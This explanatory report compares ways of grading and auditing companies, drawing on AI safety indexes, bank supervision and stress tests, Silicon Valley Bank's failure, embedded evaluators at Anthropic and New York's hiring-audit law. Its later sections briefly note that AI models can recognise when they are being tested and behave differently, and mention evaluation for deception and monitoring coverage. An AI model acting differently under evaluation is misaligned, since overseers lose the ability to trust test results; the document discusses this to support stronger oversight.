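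Graders of AI developers can counter grade inflation by raising the standard, as Wan and colleagues did, but then it is hard to tell whether a lower score means a worse company. If they keep the standard fixed, companies learn what earns points. Leslie thought health insurers might likewise change their behavior to suit the criteria, even if the criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

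The pressure to grade leniently is greater when the rated company pays the grader and can choose another one next year, as with the credit rating agencies before 2008. Published grades can be inflated even if every grader is honest. Suppose a company does not deserve a pass, and each grader independently has a 30% chance of giving it one by mistake. If the company can hire three graders and publish only the best result, it has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a pass to show customers.

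In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which suggests that changing how auditors are hired and paid can make their reports more truthful. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

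The Future of Life Institute, Stanford's researchers and SaferAI also grade companies that have not asked to be graded, which removes most of this pressure. They can still have other conflicts of interest. One member of the transparency index's team took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and stopped working on the project.

### The case for a short answer

Very few people will read a long audit report, and a parent choosing a chatbot or a manager comparing 15 suppliers would waste time trying. The Future of Life Institute has condensed the AI Safety Index report from more than 120 pages to two. The grades also helped journalists report the index's other findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the news that the largest companies had weakened their safety commitments and then gave the grades,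 so a reader who came for Anthropic's C+ would also have learned something more important.

A short warning can also change what people do. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco project with the review site Yelp. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second. The researchers changed how Yelp presented the information, while the city's inspections stayed the same.

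But people may respond to a grade without understanding it. Kim and Martin (2021) write in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that little is known about what consumers learn from such ratings. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

Grades work best when readers want roughly the same thing, as diners do when they want to avoid food poisoning. Buyers of AI want different things, so a grader should usually publish the domain scores and leave the weighting to them. In 2022 the German engineering association VDE took this approach in a specification for an AI label, with separate grades for qualities such as transparency, privacy and reliability. A label for the invented developer A might read:

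> The company scored 90 for safeguards against misuse, 40 for security of model weights, and 60 for incident reporting. An auditor tested the first two areas, while the third score is based on the company's documents. One serious finding is unresolved. In 3 of 20 sampled cases, one person copied model weights without a second approval. These scores expire in June 2027, or earlier if the company releases a new flagship model.

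This takes about 20 seconds to read. It shows the insurer the 40, separates what the auditor tested from what the company wrote, and keeps the one finding that an average would hide. If customers insist on an overall grade, the grader should cap it while a serious finding is unresolved, so that good incident reports can't make up for unprotected weights.

The grader should also publish the indicators, the weights and as much of the underlying data as it safely can. Ho recommends this for restaurant grades, because researchers and journalists can then check whether inspectors grade consistently and explain the results to everyone else. Anyone with the scores for A and B could see that the winner depends on whether misuse counts for a third or a half.

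## What does bank supervision show about secret findings and published tests?

US bank supervision offers experience with both secret findings and published tests, often for the same banks. Regulators see almost everything, give every bank a grade, and forbid the bank to make the grade public. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also publishes estimates of how much each of the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. By contrast, the people who grade AI developers publish their scores but see little of the companies' private evidence.

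### What a bank may not say about itself

Bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to changes such as rising interest rates. They also give it an overall rating. Teams of examiners examine the largest banks all year. When examiners find a fault, they can tell the bank's managers to correct it by issuing a "matter requiring attention".

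These ratings and warnings are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator even when the bank has a copy. The bank can show it to its directors and staff and, under certain conditions, to its lawyers and outside accountants. It needs the regulator's permission to show it to almost anyone else. Securities law still requires a listed bank to disclose material facts about its business. Its shareholders may therefore read that most of its deposits are uninsured, but not that examiners have criticized its plans for handling sudden withdrawals.

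The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination reports from disclosure, and in court the regulator can invoke the bank examination privilege. The privilege covers examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies, but not purely factual material. A judge can override it for good cause, for example if the evidence is important and unavailable elsewhere. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank cannot waive it to use a favorable examination in its defense.

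When a bank's problem becomes serious enough for a formal order, regulators must publish the order, as Congress has required since 1989. The public therefore learns of the worst cases, though often long after the first warning.

The main reason for secrecy is the risk of a run. A bank lends most of its deposits for years but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. If enough of them ask at once, even a sound bank may have to sell its assets cheaply and fail. Publishing an examiner's bad news could therefore cause the failure the examiner warned about. Secrecy is also meant to protect candor. A federal appeals court in Washington said in 1992 that supervision depends on an informal exchange of criticism and response, which could suffer if either side expected its words to come out in court. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure how much bankers would hide without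 secrecy.

### The tests that regulators publish

In a stress test, regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In early 2009, fear of hidden losses was itself damaging the banking system, so regulators tested the 19 largest banks against the same scenario. On May 7 they published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan. They told ten banks to raise about $75 billion in total, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America, and found that the other nine did not need to raise more.

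The economists Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices reacted by comparing each bank's return around the announcements with the return expected from movements in the wider market. Investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how short. Banks with larger capital gaps than investors had expected did worse. The economists concluded that the test had helped calm the panic by producing information that investors needed.

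There is better evidence that investors learned something than that this knowledge calmed them. The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough privately, so share prices cannot show what would have happened if regulators had published the same capital shortfalls without that promise.

Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner examined the later tests, from calmer years. An average price change can hide a test's effect, because if prices rise 2% at half the banks and fall 2% at the other half, the average is zero. They therefore measured the size of each price change regardless of direction, along with trading volume. Both were unusually high when the Fed published results, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no evidence that the Fed's tests led outside analysts to do less research of their own. Hirtle and Kovner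 worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as did Morgan and his coauthors, so both studies came partly from inside the system that ran the tests.

A price reaction shows that investors found a result informative, but the result may still be wrong. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a published European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to break it up that October.

### Can banks learn the test?

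The Fed's stress test has helped set each large bank's capital requirement since 2020, which gives banks a reason to reduce the losses it predicts for them. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 7% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second reduces its predicted loss from $800 million to $500 million and can then hold less capital, even though its true expected loss is still $700 million.

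Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses the Fed predicted for banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could have guessed much of its next result from the last one. This gave banks an opportunity to tailor themselves to the Fed's model, but it doesn't show that they did. Former Fed chair Ben Bernanke worried that banks would copy the Fed's models and all miss the same risks.

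For these reasons the Fed long withheld the full details of its models. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024, objecting that the Fed was setting capital requirements with models the public had never been able to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to ask for comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. In February 2026 it adopted that year's scenarios after taking comments. It also left the banks' existing stress-test buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider corrections to the models.

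Governor Michael Barr voted against the October proposal because he thought it would make the test easier to game. The banks' complaint was also fair, since an error in a secret model can cost a bank billions of dollars and outsiders cannot find the error. The Fed could have addressed much of that complaint by publishing the old models after replacing them, or by letting independent experts examine the current ones in confidence. It could also publish the models and vary the scenarios more, but that works less well if banks see the scenarios in advance.

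### When silence helps weak banks

In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, the economists Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner ask how much a regulator should reveal if it knows which banks are weak and investors don't. Their answer depends on how good the banks are on average.

Suppose there are eight strong banks, each worth 1.2, and two weak banks, each worth 0.4. Investors will fund a bank only if the average value of the group it appears to belong to is at least 1. The average across all ten is 10.4/10 = 1.04, so investors fund every bank if the regulator stays silent. If the regulator names the weak banks, those two lose their funding and no other bank gains any.

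With five strong and five weak banks, the average value is only 8/10 = 0.8, so investors won't fund even the strong banks if the regulator discloses nothing. If it discloses everything, they fund the five strong banks. The regulator can do slightly better by giving a "pass" to the five strong banks and one weak one. The average value of those six is 6.4/6 = 1.07, so investors fund them all.

| | Funded under silence | Funded under full disclosure | Funded under the best coarse "pass" |
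|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strong banks, two weak | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Five strong banks, five weak | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Each strong bank has 0.2 to spare and each weak one falls short by 0.6, so it takes three strong banks to offset one weak one. If the regulator passed a second weak bank, the average would drop to 6.8/7 = 0.97 and investors would fund none of the seven. The regulator doesn't have to lie, because investors can know that one of the six banks is weak as long as they don't know which. But they have to trust the regulator to stop at one, and in a panic it would be under great pressure to pass another.

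The argument fits the decision to publish in 2009, when investors doubted even the strong banks. It fits less well with the Fed's habit of publishing results in good years too. One explanation is that the model takes the quality of the banks as given, but a bank that expects a public result next June has a reason to improve before then.

The example also assumes that funding weak banks is good. This may be true if a bank's failure would spread to others, but a weak bank that keeps its funding may grow and fail later at greater cost.

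### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, failed on March 10, 2023, with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned the number seven weeks later, when the Fed published a review of its own supervision along with many of the confidential documents.

Examiners had found several of the relevant problems before the bank failed. Near the end of 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, including its preparations for an emergency. In May 2022 they criticized the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating, and in November they issued a finding about interest-rate risk. But they were slow to force the bank to act. When it failed, they were still preparing a private agreement that would have required corrections.

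About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the limit for federal insurance. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on the day it closed.

An announcement started the run, and publishing 31 findings might have started it sooner, which is an argument for secrecy. But an earlier run would probably have done less damage. In late 2021 interest rates were still low, so the bank could have sold its bonds to pay depositors without losing much on them. By early 2023 a sharp rise in rates had reduced the bonds' value. The bank had more than a year to repair its liquidity planning while the findings were secret, but it used that time badly.

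It is less clear that depositors would have used the information. The bank's public accounts already showed unrealized losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its capital, and most customers left their money in the bank. A count of 31 findings would also have meant little to them without the average for similar banks.

Publication might have helped more by exposing the supervisors to scrutiny. Journalists and members of Congress could not ask why the Fed had let the liquidity findings stay open, because they did not know the findings existed. The Fed admitted in its review that it had not acted forcefully enough. When findings are secret, officials can be lenient without the public knowing, and they also decide when a problem is serious enough for a public order.

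The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks and to escalate that criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator is concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. Because findings are confidential, it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether a fall in their number means that banks have improved or that examiners are raising fewer of the problems they see.

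### Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that embedding outside evaluators in frontier developers had "precedent in the banking industry". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and help assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished models. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

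Bank examiners are a good precedent for giving evaluators access inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before its release is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider can't test those procedures through a public product, just as a depositor can't judge a bank's emergency planning from its cash machines. Apollo tests models for deception and has taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from such access, but the incidents at OpenAI support its argument.

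The comparison is much weaker on enforcement power. Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean who studies bank regulation, describes the difference in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Bank regulators can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposes could investigate and report, but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. The table compares a bank examiner with METR's evaluators at Anthropic.

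| | Bank examiner | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the access? | The law | The company |
| What rules apply? | Banking law and capital requirements | Mostly the company's own commitments |
| What happens after a serious finding? | The regulator can order a correction | The company decides |
| Who learns of an ordinary finding? | The bank and its regulators | The public, apart from redactions |

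The evaluators have the advantage in the last row. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot silence them, and the company expects them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Examiners don't have that task, because they report to an agency that can act on what they find.

Albert Ziegler leads AI at the security company XBOW, which tests unreleased models for several developers. He told CNBC that evaluators cannot veto a release, though by recording a risk beforehand they can at least make sure the company knows about it when it decides. That is useful, but it may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its managers knew about its risks.

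### Does living with the company make an examiner too friendly?

Banking also shows that supervisors embedded in a company can come to defer to it. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks, and one reported seeing this set in within their own first three weeks on the job. Beim's report stayed confidential until a public inquiry released it in 2011. Hill also acknowledges that regulators have often been accused of growing too close to the banks they oversee, and that constant supervision is expensive, which can favor large companies over small rivals.

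The law limits some of this closeness. Senior examiners generally must wait a year after leaving the agency before taking a paid job with a bank they recently oversaw. For embedded AI evaluators, such rules come mostly from contracts and the evaluators' own policies, and staff already move between AI companies and evaluators. Joe Benton, for example, recently left Anthropic for METR to work on embedded evaluation, according to 凤凰网. That experience is valuable because few people understand both frontier models and auditing, but a bank regulator would want clear rules about which company Benton may evaluate.

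Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a body independent of the companies should decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what evaluators may examine and where their findings must go. An AI developer can now choose a different evaluator or none. Banks have sometimes had a choice too, but only among official regulators with legal powers. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and moved to an agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that agency.

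### Which reasons for secrecy apply to AI?

A bank's safety depends partly on whether people trust it, but an AI model that helps with a poisoning is equally dangerous whether or not its customers trust it. If customers learn of the fault and leave, the company loses money and the danger falls, because fewer people use the model. A young developer might lose its investors and close, but unlike a bank, it has not promised to repay its customers on demand. Fear of a run is therefore a poor reason for AI developers to keep findings secret. The closest equivalent is the risk that attackers will exploit a weakness before the company fixes it, which a short delay in publication can prevent.

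The coarse "pass" also works worse for AI. Investors who fund all six banks in the example lose on the weak one but gain on the other five. If a hospital buys a single chatbot and picks the weak one, the quality of the others won't help its patients. An insurer that covers every developer spreads its risk as the investors do, so it might accept a coarse result, but it would set more accurate prices if it knew which developer was weak.

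Protecting candor is a better reason for secrecy, because developers, unlike banks, can refuse access. It supports keeping drafts and conversations private for a while, but not hiding a confirmed finding that a company has ignored for a year.

Banks also calculate capital under common rules, whereas researchers have no settled measure of whether a model would deceive its developer. Hill adds that examiners need detailed rules on what companies may not do and what should follow a serious finding, and that frontier AI has no such rules. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An evaluator could enforce a limit if lawmakers could define the speed, but METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

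A public AI test may also be easier to optimize for than a stress test, because a developer can train a model on similar questions, while a bank has to buy and sell loans to improve its result. Models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, which Apollo Research gives as another reason for deeper access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test lets someone notice that a model did well only on the published version.

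The United States has thousands of banks, so regulators can publish totals without identifying any one bank. They can also compare a bank with similar ones, and that comparison made one bank's 31 open findings look alarming. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an anonymous total conceals little, and an average across four or five developers would be a weak standard for judging any of them.

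Hill and Raji both judge oversight by whether a bad finding has consequences. A bank examiner can work in secret and still change what a bank does, because the regulator can issue an order. An embedded AI evaluator can apply pressure mainly by publishing, so it needs to publish more than an examiner would. For each serious finding, it could publish the date it told the company, the date the company promised a fix, and whether the fix worked. A similar record for Silicon Valley Bank would have shown that its liquidity findings had been open since 2021.

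## Does publishing audit findings change anything?

Publishing audit findings can change what companies do. A company may fix a problem before the report comes out, customers or investors may react afterward, a regulator may act on the findings, or competitors may fix the same fault in their own products. Outside AI, the best evidence is of customers and investors reacting. Share prices moved when the Fed published stress test results, and Yelp users avoided restaurants with low hygiene scores. In AI, the best evidence is of companies correcting themselves.

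### Corrections before publication

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report gives a rough count of issues, which fell from 23 (6 significant) in an earlier version to 12 (3 significant) in the final one. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have disappeared. METR says Anthropic also addressed some points raised in conversation or other correspondence, so these totals may miss some corrections.

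The corrections that outsiders can identify mostly improved Anthropic's report, giving readers a clearer argument and a little more evidence, but they didn't change the models. The totals don't show whether Anthropic also changed its practices as METR recommended, or whether publication led to the corrections. Anthropic had asked for the review, and a reviewer who reported only to the company might have achieved as much.

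In 2026 the order was different, because Anthropic's February risk report was already public when METR reviewed it. METR criticized the staff survey for its small size and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes, and in May METR published an updated review that anticipated them. Anyone who read the report in the meantime relied on an argument that METR considered inadequate.

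### Gender Shades and the companies it did not name

The best-known evidence on publicly naming companies comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the researchers published the results with the companies' names.

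Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. The follow-up added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (named in the first audit) | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
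| Amazon (not named) | 8.66% in August 2018 | 31.37% in August 2018 |
| Kairos (not named) | 6.60% in August 2018 | 22.50% in August 2018 |

The three named companies clearly improved, and the audit plausibly made them do it sooner. Their competitors don't seem to fix the same problem quickly, since Amazon's and Kairos's systems still made many mistakes months after it became public.

But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by less than 4 points if it was 35% before, but by almost 19 points if it was 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A fall of almost 19 points would be slightly larger than the one at the named company that improved least. A starting rate of 50% is unlikely, but the data don't rule it out. Five companies are also a small sample, and the researchers did not choose at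 random which ones to name.

The named companies knew which benchmark the researchers used and could have tuned their software to it. They also received their results before publication, so the study can't separate the effect of a private warning from that of bad publicity. Finally, Buolamwini was evaluating the effect of her own audit. Gender Shades remains an encouraging case, but it concerned a single fault that outsiders could measure again through a commercial product. Outsiders can't repeat most of an audit of a frontier developer's internal practices.

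### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, made publishing audit findings a legal duty. The law prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

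The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The summary gives results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also state when the employer first used the tool and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminatory, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer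 can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without violating it.

Lawmakers were relying on others to react. Applicants could avoid employers with bad results, federal officials could investigate, and employers could press software vendors for fairer tools.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer and often failed to find anything after clicking through more than 15 pages. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

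Outsiders cannot tell which of the other 373 employers the law applies to, so they cannot conclude that those employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each, so it must publish an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each, so it does not have to, although the software may be equally biased. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants do not see the weights.

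Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit may or may not break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer sees a 5% chance that the city will impose a full year of fines, the expected cost is about $27,000. Publishing a low impact ratio could provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* highlights the study's suggestion that lawyers may therefore advise a company to break the city's law.

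There is some evidence that employers withhold audits. Wright and colleagues cite *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. One employer removed an audit it had already posted, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

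The law did change at least one company's behavior. The company told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and no law requires employers to publish that.

The European Commission designates the platforms that must publish audit reports under European Union law, so anyone can notice a missing report. Illinois uses a revenue threshold for frontier developers, which leaves a company less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

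### What the published audits say

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. Employers evidently do publish some unfavorable numbers, though they may still be withholding the worst ones.

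Missing data makes even the favorable ratios uncertain. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

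Some audits contained no information about real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

No one can use these documents to find out whether hiring became fairer, either. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, and some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

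### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

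The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. DCWP therefore checked only companies that had posted something, so an employer that ignored the law entirely faced less scrutiny than one that complied imperfectly.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but this is a weak defense because most complaints may never reach the agency. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Timko and Schmidt's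 firm sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

Lawyers were still describing "enforcement gaps" in August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The city may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early focus includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

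Publication had one useful effect in New York. Researchers could list the companies with audits only because those companies had published them, and the Comptroller then used the same companies to check the regulator's work. The process took two and a half years and produced mainly promises, but outsiders could not have run a similar check on Silicon Valley Bank because the findings there were confidential.

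### After the platform audits and METR's reports

Enforcement that follows a published audit may have begun for other reasons. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. But the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, almost a year before X published its first audit, so the audit cannot have prompted the investigation. To trace a design change to one of these audits, a researcher would need the auditor's recommendation, the platform's reply and a later check that the platform did what it promised. Platforms must publish the recommendation and the reply. The next year's audit should provide the check, unless a new auditor withholds its conclusion, as BDO did on some of X's duties.

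METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic changed some people's expectations within days. Mowshowitz writes that the assessment's estimate of a twofold acceleration led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his view very little, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The outside estimate mattered more to readers who distrusted the company's figure.

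The political response has so far been mostly requests for more disclosure, such as Byrne's letters to Anthropic and the call for Congress to subpoena the company. Neither restricts what Anthropic may build. Any effect on investors would be hard to isolate, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and investors were learning much else about the company at the same time.

### Can publication make things worse?

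The clearest harm in New York is false reassurance, which would leave applicants who trusted it worse off than those who had read nothing. Gerchick and colleagues describe a software vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as they could tell, the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green.

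Lawyers also influence what companies publish. One employer in Wright and colleagues' study posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that the law did not actually cover its tool. Since the Comptroller's review, DLA Piper has suggested that employers have outside lawyers examine their existing audits under legal privilege. This may lead to better audits, but the public will not see what the lawyers find. These examples show that some companies publish with lawsuits in mind, but not how often a lawyer has weakened an auditor's conclusion.

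Publication may drive companies to lenient auditors, but this is less certain. X changed auditors after a critical report, but its motive is unknown. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor marks tools as having "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, its clients may have withheld failed audits, or the tools may all have met its standards.

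The claim that companies will look less closely for faults if they must publish them is still conjecture. Wright and colleagues explain why employers have a real incentive not to know about faults, but their study could not observe tests that employers decided not to run. A company that wants to avoid learning about faults must also be free to skip the audit, and New York's employers often are, because they decide for themselves whether the law applies.

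Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would post them all in one place and keep the old versions. That would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing an audit. It would not expose an employer that never submitted one, so the city would also need a coverage rule that outsiders can check. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that reduces information about applicants to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.
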